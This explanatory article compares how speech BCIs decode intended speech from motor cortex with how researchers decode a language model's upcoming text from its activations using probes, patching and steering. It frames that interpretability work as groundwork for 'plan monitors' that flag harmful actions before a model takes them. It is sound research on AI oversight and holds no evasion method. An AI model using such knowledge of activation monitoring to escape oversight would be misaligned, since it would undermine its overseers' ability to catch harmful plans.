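# What Decoding Intended Speech from the Brain Teaches About Reading Language Model Plans from Activations

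## How speech is decoded from a brain and future text from a language model

A speech brain-computer interface (speech BCI) records brain activity and converts it into the text or sound a person is trying to produce. Its users can no longer speak intelligibly, for instance because of a brainstem stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. Some of these systems are now used outside the laboratory. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports on a man with ALS who has used an implant from the University of California, Davis every day for two years without researchers present. The university's newest work converts brain signals into an audible voice without first producing text, with a delay of 10 milliseconds, according to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak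 and sing* (2026).

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write text one small piece at a time. To produce each piece, a model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which can carry information about words it will write later. Researchers want to use this information to build a plan monitor, a system that reads activations while a model works and warns of harmful actions before the model takes them. Speech BCIs pose a similar decoding problem, but the person using one can indicate whether the decoded words were right.

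### From electrodes to a sentence

A BCI user may be attempting speech, imagining it (inner speech) or hearing it (perceived speech). Attempted speech means trying to speak aloud or mouth words, even if paralysis makes the result unintelligible or invisible. Inner speech involves no attempt to move the mouth; some people imagine the movements, and others imagine the sound of a voice. In the review *From Neurons to Conversation*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) argue that readers can't compare two studies without knowing which behaviour each one decoded. This matters especially because Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, found activity related to all three in the same areas of motor cortex. Before that study, speech BCIs relied on attempted speech.

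Willett, Kunz and colleagues built such a system for T12, a woman with ALS who could still make sounds but not understandable words (*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, 2023). Card, Wairagkar and colleagues extended the design for a man in his forties (*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, 2024). Suppose T12 wants to say "bring me the blue cup".

Her implant consists of four square arrays, each 3.2 millimetres wide with 64 electrodes. Surgeons put two in area 6v, a part of the motor cortex that controls the face and mouth, and two in area 44, a part of Broca's area that earlier research had linked with speech production. The decoder uses only the 128 electrodes in area 6v because area 44 was nearly useless. A simple classifier stayed below 12% accuracy with activity from area 44, but could tell 50 words apart with 94% accuracy from one second of activity in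 area 6v. Card's participant has 256 electrodes, all in the fold of cortex that contains area 6v, and each picks up the activity of one or a few nerve cells.

A computer first condenses the voltages. Kunz and colleagues, who later worked with both participants, describe the process. The equipment measures each electrode's voltage 30,000 times a second, a filter removes the slow waves, and the software divides the rest into bins of 10 or 20 milliseconds. For each electrode in each bin, the software counts how often the voltage crossed a set threshold, which roughly tracks nearby nerve impulses, and sums the squared voltage, which measures how strong the fast activity was. With 128 electrodes, this gives 256 numbers per bin. The software also subtracts each electrode's average, because firing rates drift during a session.

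These numbers go into a recurrent neural network, which processes a series step by step and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps. Every 80 milliseconds it outputs a probability for each of the roughly 40 phonemes, the distinct sounds that make up English words. "Bring me the blue cup" has 14 phonemes. T12 attempted speech at about 62 words a minute, so the sentence would take her nearly five seconds, and the network would produce about 60 sets of probabilities for those 14 phonemes.

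Which of the 60 belong to which sound? Nobody can mark the moments, since T12's attempts are unintelligible. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a training method that does without such marks. The network may output a phoneme several times in a row, or a "blank" that stands for no new sound, and a fixed rule merges the repeats and then drops the blanks, as Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, illustrates; the series K, K, blank, AH, AH, blank, P collapses to K-AH-P, "cup". Training raises the total probability of every series that collapses to the right phonemes, whatever the timing. In symbols, it minimises

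$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CTC}} = -\log \sum_{\pi \in \mathcal{A}(y)} p(\pi \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the neural recording, $y$ the correct phoneme sequence and $\mathcal{A}(y)$ the set of all series $\pi$ that collapse to $y$.

CTC treats the outputs at different moments as independent given the recording, and Khajehnejad and colleagues give this as a reason for adding a language model afterwards. The language model supplies a language prior, which is information about how likely words are before the decoder uses any brain data. T12's system used a trigram model, which gives the probability of each word based on the two words before it, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The system searched for the word sequence that best fit both the phoneme probabilities and the trigram probabilities.

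The network might mistake the last sound for B instead of P. Willett and colleagues found that the network mostly confused phonemes that the mouth forms in similar ways, and both B and P begin with closed lips. The phonemes would then spell "bring me the blue cub". If "cup" is more likely than "cub" after "the blue", and the network also gave P a decent probability, the system prints "cup" and corrects the error. If T12 had meant "cub", as in a toy bear, the same step could have introduced an error.

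Later systems added more language modelling. Card's system uses one language model to turn phonemes into words and two more to choose the most likely sentence. Willett, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24*, describe a public competition on T12's recordings whose baseline used a five-word model to propose sentences and a large language model to rescore them. The winning team used a version of GPT-3.5 to merge the sentences from ten separately trained decoders. Some researchers have tried to do all the decoding in one network. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) presents a decoder that outputs characters without a language model, and about 24% of the characters were wrong on the successor benchmark's validation set. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) reports that a separate language stage still gives better results on the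 shared benchmark.

Speech decoding depends on labelled examples, which the user supplies. A monitor showed T12 a sentence above a red square, and when the square turned green, she tried to say it. She did this for 260 to 480 sentences at the start of each test day, which gave about 41 minutes of data, and by the last day the training set held 10,850 sentences. During a test, decoded words appeared on the screen while she was still attempting the sentence, and she pressed a button when she had finished. Free conversation has no script to check the output against, so Card's team worked out what their participant had meant by asking him and by using the context and the decoded phonemes. They established this for 78% of his conversational sentences from the first 31 sessions. He could also use an eye tracker to mark a sentence as right or wrong.

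### Counting the errors

The standard measure is the word error rate (WER), the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the intended sentence into the decoded one, divided by the number of words intended.

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose someone intends to say "bring me the blue cup" and the decoder outputs "bring the new cup now". The decoder has dropped "me", replaced "blue" with "new" and added "now". Three errors against five intended words give a word error rate (WER) of 60%, yet the decoder also got 60% of the intended words right ("bring", "the" and "cup"). The two figures add up to more than 100% because WER also counts inserted words as errors. If the output were "bring me to the blue cup", every intended word would be present and the WER would still be 20%.

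The word error rate (WER) has no upper limit. Kunz and colleagues give the example of a decoder that outputs the correct sentence five times, which has a WER of 400%, while a decoder that outputs nothing has a WER of 100%. Reported accuracy is often 100% minus the WER. Card's "97.5% accuracy" is a WER of 2.5%, and at error rates that low, this figure is close to the percentage of words decoded correctly. For a set of sentences, researchers divide the total number of errors by the total number of intended words, so a twenty-word sentence counts more than a two-word one.

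Researchers calculate the phoneme error rate (PER) the same way, but for phonemes and usually before any language model corrects the output. In the "cub" example the PER is one in 14, about 7%. That one phoneme makes one word in five wrong, a WER of 20%, unless a language model corrects it and brings the WER to zero. T12's system had a PER of 19.7% and a WER of 23.8% with the large vocabulary. The two rates do not always rise and fall together. In the competition that Willett and colleagues ran in 2024, one team's networks had a PER of about 15% but still produced more word errors than the baseline network after a language model processed their output.

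### What a language model computes before it writes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses rhyming couplets as its test case. One example prompt contains a request for a couplet and the first line, "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break. A suitable second line is "and hoped that dawn would end the night."

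Each token occupies one position in the sequence, and at each position the model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector passes through a stack of layers. In every layer an attention step brings in information from other positions, and a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms the vector at each position separately. The model adds both results to the vector it already has:

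$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a$ is the contribution of attention, and $m$ is that of the MLP. The running total is called the residual stream. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) takes this view of the models from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). Because each layer only adds to the total, anything a researcher adds at one layer carries into all later layers.

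After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities that sum to one; *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) gives the standard account. The model uses these probabilities to select a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Attention lets each position draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole text so far (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026).

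At the line break after "fright", the model outputs probabilities for only the next token, which will open the second line. "Night" is eight words away, and the output need not reveal anything about it. To find out whether the rhyme is already present in some form, researchers have to examine the activations.

### Probes, patching and steering

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. Ma and Rui had models complete 1,000 couplets, stored the vectors along the way, and trained probes to predict the rhyming word that each model went on to write. Their probe is about as simple as a classifier can be. It multiplies the vector $h$ by a matrix, adds a constant and applies softmax, $f(h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$, and they trained a separate one for each layer and position. They then tested the probes on 200 further couplets. *Example: from the vector at the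 line break after "fright", the probe predicts "night" before the second line exists.*

A successful probe shows that the information is in the vector, but researchers have to interfere with the computation to establish that the model uses it.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with that from another run, to see whether the output changes. It takes three passes through the model, and the replacement happens in the third, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes. The first pass might process the couplet about fright and the second a couplet whose first line ends in "pain". In the third pass the model processes the first prompt again, except that at one chosen layer and position the researcher inserts the vector from the second. Since a model usually samples its words with some randomness, Ma and Rui repeated each patched run 20 times and counted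 how often the rhyme switched. *Example: with the line-break vector from the "pain" prompt in place, the second line ends in "rain" and no longer in "night".*

Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations to push the output in a known direction. One common way of finding the vector is to subtract. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took the activations for a prompt about love, subtracted those for a prompt about hate, and added the difference while the model wrote. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, did this for rhymes. They averaged the activations over 85 first lines from one rhyme family, subtracted the average for another family, multiplied the result by 1.5 and added it at a single position near the end of the first line. *Example: after a first line ending in "wing", the model Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy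 will sing"; steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".*

In that last example, the intervention came before the model had written the words leading up to the rhyme, and those words changed too, from "where true joy will" to "bathed in a golden". Patching and steering can both show such effects, and they differ mainly in what they insert into the model. A patch inserts the state from a single run, including whatever is peculiar to that run. A steering vector is an average over many runs, which cancels out much of what is peculiar to each one but requires more data.

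### What counts as better than guessing

A decoder's score means little without the chance level, which is the score a decoder would get with no useful signal. The calculation is simplest when every option appears equally often. Kunz and colleagues tested seven words this way, so blind guessing would be right one time in seven, or 14.3%.

The accuracy a probe has to beat is less obvious when categories are uneven. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four language models write 2,000 stories and trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next: a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world. Only 25.8% of the events involved a change between characters. Always predicting "no" for that category would be right 74% of the time without using the activations, so a probe has to do better than that. For similar reasons, Ma and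 Rui compared some of their probes with a predictor based only on how common each token is, and Maar and colleagues measured how often a rhyme family turns up when nothing calls for it.

Chance performance on whole sentences can't be calculated from the number of possible answers, because there is no fixed list of them. Kunz's team instead paired the decoded sentences with the wrong targets at random 10,000 times and calculated the word error rate (WER) for each shuffle. A decoder whose real WER is clearly lower than these has picked up something about the intended sentence. This is a weak requirement, because the shuffled WER can exceed 100%, the score a decoder would get by outputting no words.

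A probe can beat chance using information that is already in the text, since a reader halfway through a story can often tell what is coming. A text-only baseline predicts from the visible text without the activations, and the gap between it and the probe shows what the activations add. Jung and colleagues gave their text-only predictors exactly the part of each story that the model had written when they recorded its activations. They scored all predictors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. A constant guess scores roughly the frequency of the label. For the next event in stories by the model OLMo, the constant guess scored 0.47 and the probe 0.70. The better of their two main text-only predictors scored 0.61, so more than half of the probe's lead over guessing was available from the text.

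*Why2Speak* (2026) used the same kind of check on models that decide whether to intervene in a situation. Its text-only baseline was a classifier based on how often each word occurs. Before the model wrote any reasoning, probes did only modestly better than this baseline, so most of what looked like an early decision could have come from recognisable features in the prompt. After the reasoning, the probes did much better than the baseline.

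A text-only baseline depends on the quality of its predictor, and a stronger one might close the gap with decoding from activations. In principle the gap can always be closed, because a model computes its activations from the tokens so far, and anyone who has the model can recompute them from the text. The gap therefore measures how much easier the information is to get once the model has done that computation. Brain activity is different because no one can calculate it from the words already on the screen.

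Comparing a decoder with chance is also valid only if nobody has tuned the decoder on the test data. Trying every layer of a model, or every time window of a brain recording, and reporting the best one inflates the score. *Why2Speak* and Kunz's team both avoided this by choosing the layer or window on the training data alone and scoring it on data not used to choose it.

### How the two problems line up

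The largest practical difference is how much of the system a researcher can see. A speech BCI samples the brain at a few hundred points, and Willett and colleagues estimated that each doubling of the number of electrodes cut the word error rate by about 43%. In a language model, a researcher can read every activation exactly. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* has 32 layers, each with 4,096 residual stream numbers per position, or about 131,000 numbers per token.

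Researchers can also rerun a model with the same input and the same random choices, and it will repeat the same computation. If they change only one vector and the output changes, the change to that vector is the cause. T12's brain activity can't be repeated exactly, so to find out how an electrode responds to a word, her researchers had her attempt the word 20 times and averaged the recordings.

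The BCI user wants the decoder to work and helps it do so. T12 attempts to say the sentences on the monitor and signals when she is done, and Card's participant corrects the decoder's mistakes. Researchers who probe a language model get their labels without such help, by recording what the model writes.

| | Speech BCI | Language model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Voltages at 128 or 256 electrodes | Activations at every layer and position | Noisy sample against complete, exact reading |
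| Time | Bins of 10–20 ms; phoneme probabilities every 80 ms | Token positions | Onset of each sound unknown; place of each token known |
| Decoder | Recurrent network, then a language model | Often a linear probe | Rich language prior against little more than label frequencies |
| Labels | Sentences that the user attempts on cue | Text that the model goes on to write | Cooperation necessary for the BCI only |
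| Repetition | Many attempts, averaged | Exact reruns | Patching and steering possible only with exact reruns |
| Comparison | Shuffled sentences | Label frequencies and a text-only baseline | Activations follow from the visible text; brain activity does not |

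## Whether the decoders read speech movements, exact words or meaning

To say "cup", a person goes from an idea (something to drink from) to a word, then to its three sounds, then to movements of the tongue, lips, jaw and larynx. A decoder could use brain activity from any of these levels. Khajehnejad and colleagues link the levels to different parts of the brain. Premotor and sensorimotor cortex handle the movements, areas in the temporal lobe represent speech sounds, and frontal and temporoparietal regions help to select words and combine their meanings. Information about movement tends to be concentrated in small patches of cortex, while information about meaning is spread over much larger areas.

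A decoder's mistakes are a clue to what it is reading. If it outputs "cub" for "cup", it is probably using sounds or movements, because the two words have little else in common. If it outputs "mug" instead, that suggests it is using meaning. The clue isn't conclusive, because a language prior can replace a wrong word with one that merely fits the sentence.

Language models make no speech movements, and the closest equivalent is the next token. The level above that is the exact wording of later text, and the highest level is the subject of that text. The most accurate speech BCIs read movements, the lowest level, and recover exact words from them. Most of what researchers have decoded about a language model's future text is its subject.

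### Mouth movements in area 6v

The classifier told 50 words apart with 94% accuracy from area 6v. Willett and colleagues also had T12 make 33 movements of the face and mouth and attempt 39 single phonemes on cue. From the same area, the classifier got 92% of the movements and 62% of the phonemes right, compared with about 3% for guessing. From area 44, its accuracy stayed below 12% on these tasks too.

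The classifier probably did better on words than on phonemes because a word contains several sounds, and any of them can distinguish it from the other 49 words on the list. "Cup" and "blue" differ from start to finish, while the phonemes P and B differ only slightly. The 94% accuracy therefore doesn't show that area 6v represents words themselves, since the classifier could tell the 50 words apart by the different series of movements each one involves.

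Willett's team then looked for more direct evidence of what the area represents. Nobody could mark when T12 was attempting each phoneme, so they used the trained network to find the pattern of neural activity that most increased each phoneme's predicted probability. They then measured how similar these patterns were for each pair of consonants, and made the same comparison using sensor measurements of mouth movements from a speaker without paralysis.

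The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.61, far above what the team got by shuffling the phoneme labels 10,000 times. M, N and NG, which all send air through the nose, had similar neural patterns. W, which uses both the lips and the back of the tongue, resembled consonants made in either place. The correlation leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Some of that is expected because the movement data came from someone else and the neural patterns were estimates.

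The neural patterns for vowels also varied with tongue position, along one axis for height and another for how far forward the tongue is. But tongue position largely determines how a vowel sounds, so this result can't separate movement from sound. Better evidence comes from the days when T12 mouthed sentences without using her voice. With the large vocabulary, the word error rate was 24.7% when she mouthed and 23.8% when she vocalised. The decoder evidently worked without her making or hearing any sound, although she may still have imagined it.

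Card and colleagues found that their participant's decoder, like T12's, mostly confused phonemes that the mouth forms in similar ways. The decoder also worked when he didn't vocalise. Both networks output phonemes, but a phoneme here is in effect a label for a set of mouth movements.

In T12, both arrays in area 6v carried information about the jaw, larynx, lips and tongue, often at the same electrode, which helps explain how such small implants can be enough. The lower (ventral) array was better for decoding speech, and the upper (dorsal) one held more information about facial movements in general. In a later analysis of the recordings, adding the upper array to the lower one cut the word error rate from 32% to 21%. In Card's participant, the lower part of 6v was again the most informative site, followed by area 55b (a neighbouring area that researchers associate with language), primary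 motor cortex and the upper part of 6v.

### The gist of a story from blood flow

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can scan the whole brain without surgery, but it measures changes in blood oxygen that take roughly ten seconds to rise and fall after a burst of neural activity. At a conversational speed of about 160 words a minute, a person hears more than 20 words in that time. The effects of those words overlap in the scan, so the details of individual sounds are lost.

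*Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023) got around this by decoding meaning, which changes more slowly than sound. Each volunteer first listened to 16 hours of narrated stories in the scanner. The team used the scans to build an encoding model for each person, which takes a set of numbers that capture the meaning of a phrase and predicts the brain's response at each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue.

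To decode a new story, the system guesses and checks.

1. A language model proposes several ways to continue the text decoded so far.
2. The encoding model predicts how the person's brain would respond to each continuation.
3. The system compares these predictions with the actual recording and keeps the continuations that match best.
4. It repeats the process from each of the texts it has kept.

*Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) calls this a beam search, the usual name for a search that keeps only the best few candidates at each step. Alexander Huth, a member of Tang's team, describes the approach as Bayesian in a conference abstract (Huth gives the slowness of fMRI as the reason for it). In symbols,

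$$p(s \mid r) \propto p(r \mid s)\, p(s)$$

where $s$ is a candidate text and $r$ the recorded brain response. The language model supplies $p(s)$, how plausible the text is as English, and the encoding model supplies $p(r \mid s)$, how well the text explains the recording. T12's system runs in the other direction, from brain activity to phonemes.

The output preserves the gist better than the wording. In an example from Physics World, a volunteer heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", and the decoder's version was that "she" had not even started to learn to drive. The decoder recovered the subject of driving and the idea that something hadn't happened yet, but it replaced "I" with "she" and left out the licence. Matuschak (2023) lists the decoder's word error rate as 92 to 94%, which is hardly better than the 100% for a decoder that outputs nothing. However, word error rate is a poor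 measure of how well a decoder recovers meaning, because it counts a good paraphrase as a string of errors. According to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People’s Minds*, the output closely matched the intended meaning about half the time.

Two tests suggest that the decoder isn't just picking up a blurred version of the sound. Tang and colleagues also used it while people watched silent films, and the text it produced described some of what happened in them. The volunteers had no speech to hear, although they might have narrated the films to themselves. Doctrow reports in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* that when people told themselves a different story while one was playing, the decoder could no longer reproduce the one they were hearing. The sound still reached their ears, so a decoder that relied mainly on sound should have kept working.

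Decoders that don't require surgery can sometimes identify individual words rather than only the gist. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which record the brain's electrical and magnetic activity from outside the head and are much faster than fMRI. In data from 723 people who were reading or listening, their system could identify individual words, including some that were absent from its training data. Decoding worked better with MEG than with EEG, and better for reading than for listening. *Brain-CLIPLM*, by contrast, argues that EEG is too noisy to specify a full sentence, so its decoder first recovers a few words that carry most of the meaning and then builds a sentence around them.

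Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that when a decoder targets meaning rather than speech movements or exact words, its language prior can more easily outweigh the neural evidence. In a fluent decoded sentence about learning to drive, for example, the brain recording did little to determine many of the words.

### Whether motor cortex also contains meaning

Intracortical implants in motor cortex might pick up meaning as well as movement. In *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) used recordings from T12 and from Card's participant during both attempted and imagined speech. They report that their system, BIT, brings the neural patterns for the two kinds of speech together, and that shared semantic structure connects them.

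BIT learns in three stages. Its encoder, which processes neural recordings, first learns to fill in hidden stretches in 367 hours of recordings from people and monkeys. The encoder then learns to output phonemes. Finally, the team connects it to a language model that can also process audio, and trains the two together to write the intended sentence. This last stage includes a contrastive objective, which pulls the vector for a neural recording towards the vector for the matching sentence and pushes it away from the vectors for other sentences.

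One piece of evidence for the claim is a representational similarity analysis. For each pair of sentences, the team measured the distance between the two neural vectors and the distance between the language model's vectors for the same sentences, then correlated the two sets of distances. The correlation was higher for BIT's pretrained encoder than for encoders without pretraining. But the analysis covered only attempted speech, so it can't show what links attempted speech to imagined speech. The similarity also may not reflect meaning, because two sentences that share several words will be close together in the language model and will also involve many of the same mouth movements.

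The other analysis did compare attempted and imagined speech, using the same words for both. Zhang's team averaged a participant's neural activity for each word, separately for each kind of speech. In the original recordings, attempted and imagined words formed two groups that a straight line could separate. In BIT's vectors, the groups overlapped and a straight line could no longer separate them.

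BIT clearly does bring attempted and imagined speech together, but it is hard to attribute this to meaning, because an attempted "cup" and an imagined "cup" also share the same sounds and call for the same movements. The team also took these vectors after the last stage of training, so that they would contain semantic information. By then, training had matched neural activity to a language model's vectors, so any meaning in them could have come from that step. The team compared raw recordings with the finished system, so the overlap might have appeared earlier, when the encoder learned phonemes.

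A better test would use words that share only one of these properties. If meaning aligns attempted and imagined speech, an attempted "couch" should be close to an imagined "sofa", and "flour" should be some distance from "flower". If sound or movement aligns them, the reverse should be true.

Several of the team's other results favour sound and movement:

- Without the phoneme stage, pretraining on a large amount of data did not lead to low word error rates.
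- Language models that had also been through training on audio decoded better than text-only models of similar size.
- The encoder often confused D with T, B with P, and S with Z. The mouth forms the sounds in each pair in the same place, and they differ mainly in whether the vocal folds vibrate.
- When BIT got a word wrong, it usually chose one with a similar spelling or sound.

A system that relied heavily on meaning should make some errors of the "mug" kind, but the team doesn't single out any such pattern in its error analysis. Sound and movement are enough to account for what BIT does. The results don't rule out a contribution from meaning, and *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2024) reports that single neurons elsewhere in the brain encode meaning while people listen.

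### The subject of the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) built a counterpart to the fMRI decoder for language models. In *Parascopes*, they tried to decode an entire paragraph before the model had written any of it. They had Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, write up to a million texts containing about ten million paragraphs. Their decoders used the model's activations at a single position, the paragraph break just before the paragraph they wanted to predict.

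The researchers built two decoders. The Continuation decoder uses a second copy of the same model and requires no training. The copy's prompt is blank except for a paragraph break. The researchers replace the activations at that break with those saved from the original run, and the copy writes up to 128 tokens. It never receives the original text, so anything it gets right beyond chance must come from the transplanted activations.

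The autoencoder decoder uses SONAR, a system that compresses a passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers and can turn such vectors back into text. The researchers trained a linear map from the activations at the break to the SONAR vector of the paragraph that followed. To decode a new paragraph, they applied the map and used SONAR to turn the resulting vector into text.

To interpret the scores, they compared them with those of a model given less or more information. For the lower limit, the copy wrote a paragraph from the blank prompt alone. In other runs, they also gave it the first one, five or ten tokens of the real paragraph, leaving out paragraphs so short that this would reveal more than half of them. A decoder's performance can then be expressed as the number of revealed tokens that gives a similar score. For the upper limit, they gave the model the entire preceding text and had it write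 the paragraph again.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the results on two scales. On the subject scale, which went up to 4, two paragraphs would score 2 if their subjects were related, such as history and archaeology, 3 if they shared a general subject, such as the ancient Maya, and 4 if they shared an exact topic, such as ancient Mayan architecture. The detail scale went up to 3, with 2 for "moderate" detail, meaning that the paragraphs shared some supporting facts. The researchers also measured the overall similarity of the texts with an embedding model, which represents each text as a vector.

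| What produced the paragraph | Similarity to the real one | Related subject or closer | Moderate detail or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder decoder | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Continuation decoder | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Model with all the preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

From a blank prompt, the model reached a similarity of 0.20 and a related subject 4% of the time. With five real tokens, the similarity was 0.50, so Pochinkov and colleagues describe the information they can decode as equivalent to about five tokens of the coming text. The equivalent is much higher for subject than for detail. On subject, the autoencoder decoder outperformed a model given ten real tokens, which reached a related subject 51% of the time. On moderate detail, both decoders did worse than a model given five tokens, which reached that level 17% of the time.

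The two decoders also fail in different ways. The autoencoder decoder usually gets the general area right but the specifics wrong, plausibly because a linear map outputs something like an average when the activations fit several paragraphs, and SONAR then decodes that average into generic text. The Continuation decoder often misses the subject but is sometimes quite accurate. Neither comes close to recovering the wording, and even "related subject" is a lenient standard.

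The last row of the table also serves as a text-only baseline, because the model rewrote the paragraph from the visible text without any saved activations. This baseline did much better than either decoder, so anyone with access to the model and the text could learn more about the next paragraph by letting the model continue. The decoders measure how much information about that paragraph is present at one position.

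### Predicting features of an answer

A decoder can also ignore the wording and predict a single property of the coming text. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the activations for a prompt, before the model had produced any of its answer. The probes had to predict one of six things:

- how many tokens the answer would have;
- how many steps a solution to a maths problem would take;
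- which animal would appear in the next sentence of a story;
- which multiple-choice option the model would select after explaining its reasoning;
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct;
- whether its position on a factual claim would match the truth.

The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, and the team tested them on four chat models and their four base models. On the two numerical tasks, the probes' predictions correlated with the real values, more strongly in the chat models. On the other four tasks, the probes did better than random guessing. They also kept some of their accuracy on a different dataset for the same task, for instance when the team trained a probe on one collection of maths problems and tested it on another.

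The probes also predicted answer length better than the models' own estimates did. When Dong's team prompted chat models to estimate the length of their answers before giving them, the estimates were only slightly related to the actual length. For base models, the relationship was close to zero. The activations therefore held information about length that the models' estimates didn't reflect.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because the prompts themselves contain clues about the answers. Anyone who reads the prompt asking why oceans are important to the global ecosystem would expect a fairly long answer. A reader could also guess that a model is more likely to get an obscure medical question wrong than an easy one. A text-only baseline, like the one in Jung's study of stories, would show how much of the probes' accuracy comes from such clues. Success on a second dataset doesn't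 rule out their influence, because long questions and hard problems are recognisable there too.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) raise a more basic objection to both this work and Pochinkov's. They argue that decoding something about future text doesn't show that the model is planning it. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on doesn't need to plan, yet a probe could predict many of its later numbers. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

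They tested this on the animal task. With Llama 3 8B, one of the models in Dong's study, their probe reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.6 to 0.7 at almost every layer, similar to the original result. They then replaced the activations at the last token of one story prompt, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal (activation patching). If those activations determined the animal, the model should switch to the second prompt's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they tested, and the animal stayed the same in more than 70% of cases.

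So the probe could read the animal at a position that had little influence on which animal the model wrote, although Llama 3 8B responded to the swap more than the other models did. The experiment also left the activations for the rest of the first prompt in place, so the model could still attend to the original story when naming an animal and choose one that suited it. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features might determine the choice together, so an intervention would have to change all of them. They still think planning is unlikely here, because the sentences leading up to the animal were generic. Many other animals could replace the fox in "a small, curious fox", for example.

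### What a failed decoder can rule out

Willett and colleagues note that their failure to decode speech from area 44 agrees with recent work that questions the traditional role of Broca's area. The same classifier did very well on area 6v in the same trials, so neither a faulty method nor a lack of effort from T12 can explain the failure.

The evidence about area 44 is also limited because the two arrays there covered only a few square millimetres each, in one person with ALS, T12. The task was to repeat a cue on a screen, so T12 didn't have to decide what to say or build a sentence. If area 44 contributes mainly to those steps, the task would have engaged it very little.

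Other studies show why the recording site and the task matter. *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* describes recordings from the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, in three people listening to a 30-minute podcast. Words that were close together in a language model's vector space tended to have similar neural patterns. The match was good enough to predict the pattern for a word the researchers had left out, and it was better for vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence than for vectors that are fixed for each word. The recordings therefore contained information about words in context, which T12's isolated cues could hardly have revealed.

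There is also evidence that area 44 has a more direct role in speaking. *Broca's Area as a Pre-articulatory Phonetic Encoder* discusses one theory, that the lower part of area 44 translates syllables into instructions for the mouth, which motor cortex then carries out. Surgeons operating on awake patients can also stop their speech by applying a current to Broca's area. T12's data fit the theory poorly, because an area that prepares mouth movements should show some sign of which movements are coming. The surgical evidence could still be consistent with T12's data, because a current can affect a larger area than an array records from and may also disrupt connected regions. *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* reports single neurons a little further up the frontal lobe, close to area 55b, that track the sounds of words during natural speech. The failure in area 44 is therefore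 weak evidence about the frontal lobe as a whole.

Studies of language models have also produced negative results. Pochinkov's team tried to decode an outline of the entire text from activations at the line break after the prompt. They had a larger model summarise each text in a few bullet points and trained a linear map to predict the SONAR vector of the summary. The decoded outlines matched the subject at least moderately 54% of the time, but only 24% contained even minimal matching detail. When the team decoded just the next paragraph, more than half of the results contained at least that much detail. Either this small model doesn't plan its texts in outline, or the information is there in a form that a linear map can't extract.

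The team favours the first explanation because of a further experiment. They switched to Gemma 2 9B, which has separate tokens for a full stop and a paragraph break, and had it write pairs of paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain followed by ancient Mayan architecture. They then applied the Continuation decoder 64 times at each position from ten tokens before the break to ten tokens after it. Across 20 pairs of topics, the decoded text's similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The second topic seemed to appear only when the model reached the break, and the researchers call the model "relatively myopic".

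Another possible explanation is the decoder's design. The Continuation decoder gives the activations at one position to a copy of the model, which continues writing from there. In the middle of a paragraph about blockchain, the copy would naturally write more about blockchain, even if the activations also contain information about what comes after the paragraph. The decoder would miss that information because it only shows what the model is about to write. In a related experiment, the team's prompt named both topics from the start, so the model could retrieve the second topic from the prompt when needed instead of carrying it at every position.

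Dong's study has a similar ambiguity. When the team applied their probes at later points in an answer, accuracy fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret the dip as the model planning less and working more from token to token. But they had trained the probes on activations from the end of the prompt. If the model represents the same information differently once it is writing, the probes would do worse even with no information lost.

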